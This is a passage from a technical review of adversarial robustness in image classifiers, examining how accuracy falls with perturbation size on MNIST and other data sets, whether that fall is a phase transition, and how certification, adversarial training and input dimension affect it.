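Mądry and colleagues reported that their network also resists ℓ2 attacks, with "quite good accuracy" even at ε = 4.5. Their published curve implies a half-accuracy size above 5. Schott and colleagues found 1.4 for the same network because they included the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. This attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Schott and colleagues' gradient-based ℓ2 attack with many small steps gave a median distance of 4.8.

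*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the slow decline in this network's accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations to the attack. Adversarial training leaves the gradient close to zero in parts of the input space, so a gradient-based attack needs many more iterations to make progress. For one image of a zero, the attack found an error at a distance of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and at 2.1 after 10,000. The paper suggests that a better attack could turn the slow decline into a quick drop.

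Shafahi and colleagues measured ℓ2 robustness curves for adversarially trained MNIST networks and found that the networks changed suddenly from highly robust to highly susceptible as ε passed a critical value. They suspected that the networks were operating near the fundamental limit in their theorem for the cube. They generated the adversarial examples with 100-step PGD, and PGD overestimated the distances to adversarial examples for Mądry and colleagues' network. If it did so here too, accuracy actually falls at a smaller ε than their curves suggest, and the fall may have a different shape.

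Shafahi and colleagues also give no numerical value for the fundamental limit in their comparison. The theorem's threshold depends on the peak density U, which they did not estimate for the digits, even with noise added. They acknowledge that nobody can know the exact limits for real image data, but they argue that the curves widen in proportion when they enlarge the images, as the theory predicts for the limits.

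### Certified networks

Only certified accuracy can prove that a network's accuracy does not fall until the perturbation exceeds a given size. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to be easy to certify. By the end of training, their loss gives equal weight to the clean image and to the worst scores that interval arithmetic allows, with the correct label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. They start training at ε = 0 and raise ε slowly because the method is otherwise unstable.

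For comparison, they also trained networks conventionally and with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and attacked these with PGD. The table gives each method's best result at each perturbation size, so results in different rows can come from different networks. Both robust networks were trained at ε = 0.2 in the first row and at ε = 0.4 in the others.

| ε in ℓ∞ | Standard, under PGD | Adversarially trained, under PGD | Interval-trained, certified |
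|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.28% | 98.66% | 97.77% |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 97.61% | 95.52% |
| 0.3 | 0.37% | 96.27% | 91.95% |
| 0.4 | at most 0.37% | 94.48% | 85.12% |

The last column gives proven accuracy and the other two give upper bounds, so the adversarially trained network is not necessarily the more robust one. Interval training slightly lowers accuracy on unaltered digits. The network in the last three rows misclassifies 1.66% of them, compared with 0.70% for the adversarially trained network and 0.65% for the standard one. However, the interval-trained network's robustness takes little computation to verify. Interval arithmetic alone certifies 84.99% at ε = 0.4, almost as much as the exact solver.

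These results date from 2018 and no longer show the best that training can achieve. Progress was already fast then. The earlier methods that Gowal and colleagues cite had certified accuracies of 57% and 81% at ε = 0.3, compared with their 92%. But their certificate at ε = 0.4 remains valid, so an MNIST classifier with at least 85.12% accuracy at that perturbation size exists.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that adversarial training on MNIST stopped lowering the training loss once ε exceeded about 0.35. The certified network shows that accurate classification is possible beyond this value, so the obstacle was in the training rather than in the digits. The paper proposes a different choice of initial weights to overcome it.

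### How far the fall moves

The half-accuracy sizes from these studies differ by a factor of about five in ℓ∞:

| Network | Source | Clean accuracy | Half-accuracy size, ℓ∞ | Half-accuracy size, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Schott and colleagues | 99.1% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| Standard | Johnson and Rim | 99.48% | 0.085 | 1.1 |
| Standard | Gowal and colleagues | 99.35% | 0.1 to 0.2 | not measured |
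| Standard, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | Schott and colleagues | 98.5% | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 size of about 0.7 | Johnson and Rim | 99.46% | 0.148 | above 1.4 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ size of 0.3 | Schott and colleagues | 98.8% | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ size of 0.4 | Gowal and colleagues | 99.30% | 0.4 to 0.5 | not measured |
| Interval-trained, ℓ∞ size of 0.4 | Gowal and colleagues | 98.34% | 0.4 to 0.5 (proved) | not measured |

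A stronger attack could lower any of the measured sizes. Only the last row is bounded both above and below, because the certificate covers 0.4 and the grey-image limit applies at 0.5. A stronger attack could therefore lower the standard networks' figures and widen the gap, but could not close it.

The ratio of the ℓ2 half-accuracy size to the ℓ∞ one also differs between networks, so no single conversion factor fits MNIST. Dohmatob's corollary divides the ℓ2 threshold by 28 to obtain the ℓ∞ threshold, but the measured ratio is about 14 for Schott and colleagues' standard network and about 4 for the network trained at ε = 0.3.

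The last row of the table matters most for the concentration theory. An upper bound on adversarial accuracy that holds for every classifier with a given clean error can't be lower than the accuracy of the best such classifier. For a clean error of 1.66%, the bound must therefore allow at least 85.12% accuracy at ε = 0.4. Bounds of Dohmatob's kind become looser as the clean error shrinks, so they must allow at least as much for the three standard networks, whose clean errors are all below 1%. Yet all three lose more than half of their accuracy by ε = 0.2. This fall is due to the networks, and any limit imposed by the digits can only take effect at much larger perturbations.

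The same conclusion follows if one accepts the corollary for ℓ∞, although it is false in general. The noise level σ belongs to the data, so it is the same whichever network classifies them. If the certified network's overall figures also hold for a typical digit class, the corollary is compatible with them only if

28 × 0.4 ≤ σ(√(2 log(1/0.0166)) + √(2 log(1/0.8512))) = 3.43σ,

which means that σ is at least 3.26. For a network with 2% clean error, like Dohmatob's, the predicted threshold is then at least 0.33. Johnson and Rim's standard network has no accuracy left at less than half that size. If Dohmatob's network behaved similarly, its fall came long before the point at which the corollary begins to limit accuracy, and the theorem does not explain it.

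The evidence in ℓ2 is weaker because it rests on attacks. Schott and colleagues measured their largest ℓ2 half-accuracy size, 2.3, for a classifier that fits a separate generative model to each digit and picks the one that best explains the image. They could prove an average distance of only 0.69 for this classifier, which is less than the 1.1 at which standard networks lose half of their accuracy. At an ℓ2 size of about 1.4, Johnson and Rim found 76% accuracy with adversarial training and 18% without it. This suggests that training moves the ℓ2 fall too, but the result has no certificate.

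## Judging whether the fall is a phase transition

A physical system has a phase transition only in the limit of infinite size, because any finite system changes smoothly. The same standard works for classifiers. The relative width of the fall is the transition width divided by the half-accuracy size. Accuracy has a phase transition in the strict sense if the relative width shrinks towards zero as the system grows, where growth could mean more pixels, a larger network or more training data. A single curve from one network can't meet this standard, however steep it looks. Its apparent steepness also depends on the scale of the axis, whereas the relative width is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

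### The relative width of a linear classifier

Linear classifiers on Gaussian data are simple enough to solve exactly. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, consider two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix. For a classifier with weights w,

adversarial accuracy at ε = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖r)/s),

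where ‖w‖r is the dual norm of the weights and s is the standard deviation of the score w·x within a class. At ε = 0 this is the clean accuracy, Φ(m), with m = w·μ/s. Accuracy reaches 50% at ε = w·μ/‖w‖r. It passes 90% and 10% at a distance of 1.28s/‖w‖r on either side, so the transition width is 2.56s/‖w‖r. Dividing one by the other gives

relative width = 2.56/m.

The norm, the input dimension and the covariance all cancel, and only the clean error remains. For ℓ2 attacks on a class with standard deviation σ in every direction, accuracy is Φ(m − ε/σ), and the fall looks like this:

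| Clean error | Half-accuracy size | Fall from 90% to 10% | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0 to 2.56σ | 2.00 |
| 2% | 2.05σ | 0.77σ to 3.34σ | 1.25 |
| 0.2% | 2.88σ | 1.60σ to 4.16σ | 0.89 |
| one in a million | 4.75σ | 3.47σ to 6.03σ | 0.54 |

At 2% clean error the fall is gradual, because its width is 1.25 times the half-accuracy size. Lowering the clean error sharpens the fall very slowly. Halving the relative width from 1.25 requires a thousandfold reduction in clean error, to 0.002%, and a relative width of 0.1 would require a clean error of about one in 10¹⁴⁴.

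Concentration does limit the absolute width of the transition, for any classifier. At the ε where accuracy is 90%, the expanded error set covers 10% of a Gaussian class. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding it by another 2.56σ covers at least 90% of the class. The transition width in ℓ2 is therefore at most 2.56σ, and the linear classifier attains this maximum. But this width is narrow only if the half-accuracy size is many times σ, and by the exact Gaussian bound, this is possible only when the clean error is extremely small.

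The transport bound can make the fall look misleadingly sharp. At 2% clean error, the bound drops from 90% to 10% over a range of 1.69σ centred near 4σ, a relative width of about 0.42. The best possible curve for the same class has a relative width three times as large.

### Two ways of adding features

For the averaging classifier under ℓ∞ attack, adding features at a fixed clean error moves the fall to smaller ε but does not make it sharper relative to its position. At 2% clean error, going from 100 to 10,000 features reduces the half-accuracy size from 0.205 to 0.0205 and the transition width from 0.256 to 0.0256. The 10,000-feature curve looks abrupt on a plot that runs from 0 to 0.5, but the two curves are identical when ε is divided by each curve's half-accuracy size.

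If the shift per feature stays fixed instead, the relative width does shrink to zero. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, but the clean error also shrinks to zero. With 10,000 features and a shift of 1, accuracy falls from 90% at ε = 0.987 to 10% at ε = 1.013, and the clean error is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴.

These values come from Dohmatob's puzzling caption for the simulated task. The caption also describes a slow initial decline, which is another reason to doubt the values, because the best classifier for such data would show no visible decline before ε = 0.95.

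### Fitting a measured curve

A slow decline followed by a fast one is weak evidence for a threshold, because smooth curves can have this shape too. For the linear classifier with 2% clean error, the logarithm of accuracy falls at a rate of 0.05 per σ at ε = 0, 0.80 at the half-accuracy size and 2.3 at 4σ. The rate rises steadily, with no break at any ε.

Each candidate shape can be tested by transforming the curve so that the shape would become a straight line. The last column below applies these transformations to Johnson and Rim's standard MNIST network. Each entry is the slope of the transformed curve between ε = 0.1 and 0.125 divided by its slope between 0.025 and 0.05, so a perfect fit would give 1.

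| Shape of the fall | Plot | Against | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log accuracy | ε | 31 |
| Gaussian tail starting at zero | log accuracy | ε² | 10 |
| Gaussian tail starting at a threshold | √(−2 log accuracy) | ε | 4.9 |
| Normally distributed distances | Φ⁻¹(accuracy) | ε | 2.1 |
| Log-normal distances | Φ⁻¹(accuracy) | log ε | 6.5 |

None of the five shapes matches the curve. It falls faster than an exponential, so "exponentially fast" is the wrong description. A normal distribution of distances comes closest, but the curve starts falling more slowly and ends more steeply. The log-normal shape fails because its long upper tail would leave some digits correctly classified at large ε, whereas this network's accuracy is already zero at ε = 0.15.

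The third row needs more care because Dohmatob's bound has this form only beyond its threshold ε₀, where a straight line would have slope 1/σ and reach zero at ε₀. Even in the steep part of the curve the slope keeps rising, so σ comes out as 0.033 from the points at 0.075 and 0.1, and as 0.024 from those at 0.1 and 0.125. (In ℓ∞, the corollary has σ/√d in place of σ.) The later pair also puts the threshold at 2.5σ, but the formula requires 3.2σ for a clean error of 0.52%. The curve therefore does not follow the bound's shape, though this does not refute the bound, since an upper bound can be true without matching the curve below it.

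The relative width of the curve is about 0.78. A linear classifier on Gaussian data with the same clean error would have a relative width of 1.00, so the network's accuracy falls somewhat more sharply, though far from abruptly. The accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' certified network falls more sharply still, with most of the drop inside a range of perturbation sizes at most a quarter of its half-accuracy size, but the limited pixel range causes this drop.

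Fitting lines to points on the accuracy curve is good enough to rule out some shapes, but not to choose between shapes that fit almost equally well, because neighbouring points share most of their images and so their errors are not independent. A better method is to count the images that first become misclassified in each interval of ε and find the parameters that make those counts most likely. Images misclassified at ε = 0 and images still classified correctly at the largest ε each need a separate category. Data simulated from the fitted shape and rounded to the same grid can then be used to estimate how large a mismatch chance alone would produce.

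### Distances image by image

The most direct evidence on the shape of the fall comes from verifiers, which avoid the errors of a weak attack. Bosman and colleagues searched for each image's distance by running two verification queries at a time, with a one-hour limit per query. Searching for 2,301 distances on the 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks took about 8,100 processor hours, or 3.5 hours per distance. The verifier left a gap in only 2.6% of the searches.

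They compared the distances with a log-normal distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. With 100 images, the standard 5% cut-off is a gap of 13.6 percentage points. This cut-off applies only when the distribution is fixed in advance. If its parameters are estimated from the same images, the cut-off should be about 8.9 points, so the standard test is too lenient.

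Bosman and colleagues also measured 400 more training images for five of the networks, and the test rejected the log-normal shape on this larger sample. They attribute the rejection to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for distances on a grid. Their concern about the grid is fair, especially for their least robust network, where half of the distances lie within about the first ten grid steps. But a larger sample mainly lets a test detect smaller departures from the log-normal. The simplest reading is that the log-normal is only a useful approximation for these networks.

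The log-normal fit does not carry over well to other networks. Bosman and colleagues tested ten more MNIST networks that were convolutional, adversarially trained or both, and nine failed on test images. The tenth passed, but the verifier left gaps for 98% of its images, so the distances for that network are only rough lower bounds. Johnson and Rim's network is also convolutional, so its poor log-normal fit is in line with these results.

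In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) concluded instead that the distances often follow a normal distribution, roughly as a linear classifier on Gaussian data would produce. They computed distances for 100 correctly classified images on each of 34 networks, 31 of them trained on MNIST, and applied the D'Agostino–Pearson test, which checks whether a sample is too lopsided or has the wrong tails for a normal distribution. They report that 25 networks passed at the 5% level and nine failed, but at least 12 of the p-values in their table are below 5%.

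The two findings are hard to reconcile. A log-normal distribution with the spread that Bosman and colleagues typically found is strongly lopsided, and 100 images should be enough to distinguish it from a normal one. The difference may come from the verifiers. Liu and colleagues mostly used a fast method that gives only a lower bound on each distance. On one small network, where they also computed exact distances, the nonzero bounds were between 44% and 100% of the exact values. If the bounds are looser for the more robust images, they shorten the upper tail and make the distribution look more symmetrical. The exact distances for the small network also failed the normality test, so the only evidence for a normal distribution comes from approximate distances.

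The relative width hardly depends on which family is right. It is calculated from only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the distances, and for both families it is close to 2.56 times the standard deviation divided by the mean. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues estimated low percentiles of this kind with and without assuming a log-normal shape. To identify the more robust of two networks reliably, they needed about 100 images with the assumption and at least 200 without it. The assumption fails for many networks, so it is safer to use at least 200.

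### Comparing networks of different sizes

The 400-image samples allow a rough test of the strict definition. The relative widths below follow from the means and standard deviations that Bosman and colleagues report for ℓ∞ changes.

| Hidden layers | Clean accuracy on training set | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 256 units | 99.5% | 0.039 | 0.017 | 1.12 |
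| 4 of 256 units | 99.1% | 0.072 | 0.032 | 1.14 |
| 6 of 256 units | 99.7% | 0.069 | 0.031 | 1.16 |
| 8 of 200 units | 95.7% | 0.067 | 0.033 | 1.27 |
| 2 of 256 units, less accurate | 74.5% | 0.028 | 0.024 | 2.20 |

Increasing the number of hidden layers from two to six leaves the relative width at about 1.1, with small differences that are within sampling error. The first and last networks are the same size, but their relative widths differ by a factor of two. In this small sample, what a network has learned affects the relative width more than its size does. None of the five networks has an abrupt fall, and the fall shows no sign of sharpening as networks grow. The comparison covers only depth, with one network per size and an input dimension of 784 throughout. A proper test would require training several networks at each size, keeping the clean error constant, and checking whether the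 relative width declines as size increases.

Part of the fall's width comes from mixing different kinds of images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that on MNIST the distribution of distances differs significantly between digit classes in most cases. Pooling the classes therefore makes the curve wider than it is for each class separately. If distances vary as much between class averages as they do within each class, pooling makes the fall about 40% wider. The relative width should therefore also be computed for each class.

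An image's distance also depends on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the test images by distance for each of the 12 networks and compared the rankings. The correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Some digits are easier to attack in general, but much of the spread in distance is specific to the network.

### A proved transition in the training data

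Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved a phase transition in adversarial classification, but for a different quantity. They studied whether a linear classifier can fit its training data robustly, meaning that it labels every training example correctly under every change of size at most ε. As the number of examples n and the number of features d grow with a fixed ratio n/d, the probability that such a classifier exists approaches 1 if the ratio is below a critical value and 0 if it is above.

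The critical ratio falls as ε grows. For two Gaussian classes with equal spread in every direction, ℓ2 changes, and a separation that gives the best classifier a 2% clean error, their formula gives a critical ratio of 23.4 examples per feature at ε = 0. The ratio falls to 2.2 when ε is half the best classifier's half-accuracy size, and to 0.42 when ε equals that size. With 784 features, these ratios correspond to roughly 18,300, 1,700 and 330 training examples.

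For a fixed amount of training data, there is therefore a critical ε beyond which no linear classifier can fit the data robustly, and this threshold becomes perfectly sharp in the limit. Crossing it would change whether adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on its training set, but it does not make accuracy on new images collapse. In the same limit, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi keep the distance between the class means bounded, so the clean error cannot vanish. Each trained classifier's accuracy on new data still follows the smooth formula Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖r)/s), with a relative width of 2.56/m that does not shrink to zero.

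## Measuring how the threshold moves with image size

A phase transition in the strict sense requires the fall in accuracy to sharpen as the system grows, and one way to enlarge the system is to use larger images. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The enlarged images have 784b² values but contain no new information, so the task stays the same. Comparing existing data sets would not isolate the effect of image size, because photographs differ from handwritten digits in much more than the number of pixels.

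Copying pixels also changes the scale of distances. Enlarging a perturbation in the same way multiplies its ℓ2 norm by b and its ℓ1 norm by b², and leaves its ℓ∞ norm unchanged. The average ℓ2 norm of a digit is about 9.2 at 28 pixels on a side, so it is about 18.4 at 56 and 36.8 at 112.

### The limit for all classifiers

A(ε) is the highest adversarial accuracy that any classifier can reach on the original digits at ℓ2 perturbation size ε, and A_b(ε) is the same limit on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues prove in effect that A_b(bε) = A(ε) by converting classifiers for one image size into classifiers for the other.

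1. Take any classifier for enlarged digits. It can also classify original digits if one enlarges them first. A change of size ε to the original then becomes a change of size bε to the enlarged image, so an attacker who can fool the combined classifier with ε can fool the large-image classifier with bε. Hence A_b(bε) ≤ A(ε).
2. Take any classifier for original digits. It can also classify enlarged digits if one first averages each block back to a single pixel. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so averaging divides the ℓ2 norm of a change by at least b. A change of size bε to the enlarged image therefore reaches the classifier as a change of size at most ε. Hence A_b(bε) ≥ A(ε).

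The printed theorem considers a single class and allows every classifier. This makes it vacuous, because a classifier that labels every image as a 7 is right on every 7, however the image is perturbed. The proof still works if accuracy is measured over all ten classes, or if the theorem is restricted to classifiers with a given clean error, since neither conversion changes the label of an unperturbed digit. It also works in other norms, with the limit growing by a factor of b² in ℓ1 and staying the same in ℓ∞.

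Copying pixels stretches the whole limiting curve by a factor of b in ℓ2, so its half-accuracy size and transition width both grow by b and its relative width stays the same. Copying therefore cannot turn a gradual limiting curve into an abrupt one. It also cannot test the factor 1/√d in Dohmatob's ℓ∞ corollary, because the noise level of the enlarged class rises from σ to bσ, which exactly cancels the increase in √d.

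### Networks at 28, 56 and 112 pixels

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks at three image sizes, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger input. With standard training, the networks became much easier to fool as the images grew, even with perturbations of the same absolute ℓ2 size. Larger images of the same digits need not make a network easier to fool. The standard MNIST network that Schott and colleagues tested had an ℓ2 half-accuracy size of 1.1. Averaging each block of pixels into one before passing the image to such a network would raise this to 2.2 at 56 pixels and 4.4 at 112.

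With adversarial training, the width of the curve doubled from 28 to 56 pixels and again from 56 to 112. This is weak evidence for Shafahi and colleagues' suspicion that the networks were close to the fundamental limit, because it shows only that adversarial training works equally well at all three image sizes. A network far below the limit would show the same doubling if it learned to average the blocks.

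The doubling is also evidence against a phase transition in the strict sense. If the whole curve doubles in width at each step, the fall is equally sharp relative to its position at 784 and at 12,544 values per image, despite the sixteenfold increase in dimension.

### Digits and photographs of the same dimension

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits at 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both data sets have ten classes. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

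Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the peak density U in their bound for the cube. Neighbouring pixels are less correlated in photographs than in digits, so classes of photographs should be more spread out and have a smaller U, which makes the bound stricter. They treat U informally as an inverse measure of image complexity, and suggest that complexity, more than dimension, explains why adversarial training works so much better on MNIST.

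Part of the ℓ2 gap comes from the enlargement, which doubles all distances between digits. The gap remains large in the ℓ∞ norm, which avoids this problem. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Risse and colleagues attacked kept only 40% accuracy at 1/255, while standard MNIST networks fall to 50% accuracy at about 20/255.

The comparison is good evidence that dimension alone does not determine robustness. It is weaker evidence that complexity does, because the two data sets also differ in clean error and in the distances between classes, and Shafahi and colleagues did not estimate U for either one.

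### Why gradients grow with dimension

The decline of the standard networks needs an explanation based on the networks themselves. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) offer one in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They argue that theories like Shafahi and colleagues' attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, although higher resolution should make images easier to classify.

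Near a given image, the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, so an ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises it by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient. For a single neuron connected to all d pixels, programmers usually draw the initial weights at random with variance 1/d, which keeps the neuron's output on the same scale for any d. Such weights have an ℓ1 norm of about 0.80√d, so an attack of size ε can shift the output by about 22ε for 784 pixels and 89ε for 12,544.

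Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in deep networks. The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Wider layers add more paths but have smaller weights, and the two effects cancel. The mean squared derivative is 1/d for almost any architecture, so the gradient's ℓ2 norm does not depend on d and its ℓ1 norm grows like √d.

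The proof makes several assumptions:

- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated.
- Each ReLU unit is off half of the time, regardless of the weights.
- Every pixel has the same kinds of path to the output.

Fully connected and convolutional networks satisfy these conditions at least approximately before training, but networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, do not. Layers that average neighbouring units also break the conditions, because their fixed weights are smaller than the random ones, which should shrink the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each type and found that those with averaging layers were more robust than those without, at nearly the same clean accuracy. But the improvement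 was smaller than predicted, and after training the gradients of the averaging networks were about ten times their initial size.

### Whether the growth survives training

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the proof no longer applies. To test whether its conclusion still holds, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength, all with the same number of parameters.

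After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, which increases eightfold over this range. The networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, but their clean accuracy did not change. Since copying pixels does not change the best possible ℓ∞ accuracy, the added vulnerability must come from the networks. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of 1/255, so the experiment shows that more images lie very close to an error as the dimension grows, but it does not locate the half-accuracy size.

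Training can leave the problem in place, as in a network with a fully connected first layer. The b² copies of a pixel are always equal in clean images, so training on these images changes the copies' weights by equal amounts. The random initial differences between these weights therefore never shrink, unless the training method penalises large weights. These differences have no effect on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing each copy separately. For b = 4, they account for 15/16 of the squared length of the initial weights.

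Adversarial training uses images in which the copies differ, so it can reduce these leftover weights. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability depended less on image size as they strengthened the adversarial training, until the dependence disappeared. By then, clean accuracy had begun to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was essentially the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

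Real high-resolution images contain detail that copied pixels do not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also built a data set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, 256 pixels on a side, with smaller versions of each. After ordinary training, networks were again more vulnerable on larger images. But with adversarial training, they reached a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones. Higher resolution can therefore improve robustness if the training makes use of the extra detail.

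### Theorems on random networks

The gradient can change along a perturbation, so a large gradient at the input does not prove that a small perturbation changes the label. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri prove in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that a small perturbation does change the label in untrained networks with a fixed number of layers, independent Gaussian weights and a single output whose sign is the label. For any fixed input x, a step along the gradient of length at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d flips the sign with high probability.

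The reason is easiest to see for a linear function w·x with random weights. The direction of w is independent of x, so only about 1/√d of the length of x lies along w, and an attacker needs to cancel only that part. Bartlett and colleagues show that the same argument works for a random ReLU network because the network is almost linear in a large enough region around x. Their result extends earlier proofs that covered two-layer networks and networks whose layers shrink rapidly in width.

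Bartlett and colleagues' result is asymptotic. The constant in the step length grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a very high power of the logarithm of the widest one. Even for one hidden layer, and with an unspecified constant set to 1, this requires more than 10⁷⁰⁰ units. For real networks, the theorem is useful mainly because it identifies a mechanism. They also prove that the mechanism fails in very deep random networks, whose output is nearly constant, and they leave open whether trained networks remain close enough to linear for it to apply.

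The root-mean-square pixel value, ‖x‖/√d, is about 0.33 for a typical digit, and copying pixels does not change it. At any image size, half of all random linear functions change sign within an ℓ2 distance of 0.22 from such a digit. The half-accuracy size of standard MNIST networks is about 1.1, so training has moved the boundary roughly five times as far away.

These results predict how the half-accuracy size should change when each pixel becomes a b × b block:

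| Classifier | Half-accuracy size, ℓ2 | Half-accuracy size, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | multiplied by b | unchanged |
| 28-pixel network with block averaging | multiplied by b | unchanged |
| Network with random weights | about the same | divided by b |

Training a network at b = 1, 2 and 4 and measuring its curve in both norms shows which row it resembles. In ℓ2, the results for Shafahi and colleagues' adversarially trained networks matched the first two rows. The results for their standard networks were worse than the last row, since these networks became easier to fool at the same ℓ2 size. If the ℓ∞ threshold moves towards zero as b grows, the cause is a weakness in the network, because the task has not become harder.

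### Random noise and attacks

Random noise of the same length as a successful attack almost never changes the label. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a simple reason. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and at distance ε, and that the noise is uniform in a ball of radius r around the image. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

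½(1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

For images of 784 pixels and random noise up to five times as long as the smallest attack, the probability that the noise crosses the decision boundary is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. An attack puts the whole change in the direction of the nearest point on the boundary, whereas random noise spreads it over all d directions, where d is the number of pixels. Noise has a 16% chance of crossing the boundary when its length is about √d times the distance to the boundary. That factor is 28 for MNIST and 112 for digits enlarged to 112 × 112 pixels. An accuracy curve measured with random noise therefore puts the threshold much too high, and the error grows with image size.

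Sutton and colleagues tested this on four data sets. For three of them, they trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. They searched for the smallest change along the gradient direction that fooled the network, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The last three columns below cover only images for which this search succeeded, and count an image as fooled if any of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the network's answer. For the first three data sets, the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

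| Test images | Values per image | Fooled by attack | Noise up to 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

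Noise twice as long as the adversarial perturbation caused errors on fewer than one image in 250, even with 2,000 tries. Noise ten times as long as the perturbation still caused errors on only a small share of the ImageNet photographs, which have by far the most values per image.

Noise nevertheless succeeded much more often than it would if the boundary were flat and at the recorded distance. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the length, the formula implies that 2,000 tries should fool at most 0.02% of the images, but Sutton and colleagues measured 40.6%. One likely reason is that their attack searches only one direction per image, so it overestimates the distance to the nearest error. If the recorded distances were about 1.6 times too long, a flat boundary would give roughly the measured figure. The boundary may also bend towards the image, which would make it easier for noise to reach.

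The difference between noise and attacks also depends on whether there is a gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed two classes that fill the halves of a ball and meet along the flat face. Because these classes touch, random noise of a fixed length changes the label with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows. If a gap of fixed width separates them, the probability falls exponentially with the dimension.

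Adding random noise during training is correspondingly ineffective as a defence. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that even large noise did little to protect the networks from attacks and greatly reduced their accuracy.

### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, propose another reason why networks may become more fragile as the dimension d grows. They argue that a network often bases its decision on a small part of the features that distinguish the classes, so an attacker has to change only that part. In their examples, the network withstands perturbations only about 1/√d the size of those the best classifier can withstand.

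Gao and colleagues' simplest example has d random Gaussian inputs, each with its own label. A linear network scores each input 1 for its own label and 0 for every other. The weights for one label must then be perpendicular to the other d − 1 inputs, which leaves only one direction. An input is about √d long but extends only about 1 in that direction, so a change of constant size alters its label. A classifier that picks the nearest training input withstands changes of up to about √(d/2), or 20 for d = 784. They prove similar results for deeper linear networks and for two classes with 2^d inputs in total.

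The examples depend on the network fitting exact scores with a linear function. For networks with nonlinear units, the analysis relies on a local linear approximation. Under this approximation, if the gradient has a similar size throughout, the ratio of the network's robustness to the best possible robustness should equal the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction to the nearest image of another class.

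Gao and colleagues checked this on a convolutional MNIST network with five images of a seven. They erased part of the upper stroke of each seven until the network labelled it as a 1, and took half the ℓ2 distance between the two images as the robustness of an ideal classifier. The attacks they found were 25% to 82% as long as this half-distance. Predictions from the cosines at the original images ranged from 22% to 33%, and only one of the five was close. Averaging the gradient along the path between the two images gave good predictions for four.

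These ratios are far from 1/√784, which is under 4%, so the check does not support the factor 1/√d on MNIST. The benchmark is also doubtful, because the network determined how much of the stroke to erase. On four ImageNet photographs of English springers, the size of the attacks was about 6% to 7% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. But two photographs of dogs differ in background and pose as well as breed, and a much smaller change might turn one breed into the other. An ideal classifier could therefore be far less robust than this distance suggests.

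## Testing whether concentration of the data explains the fall

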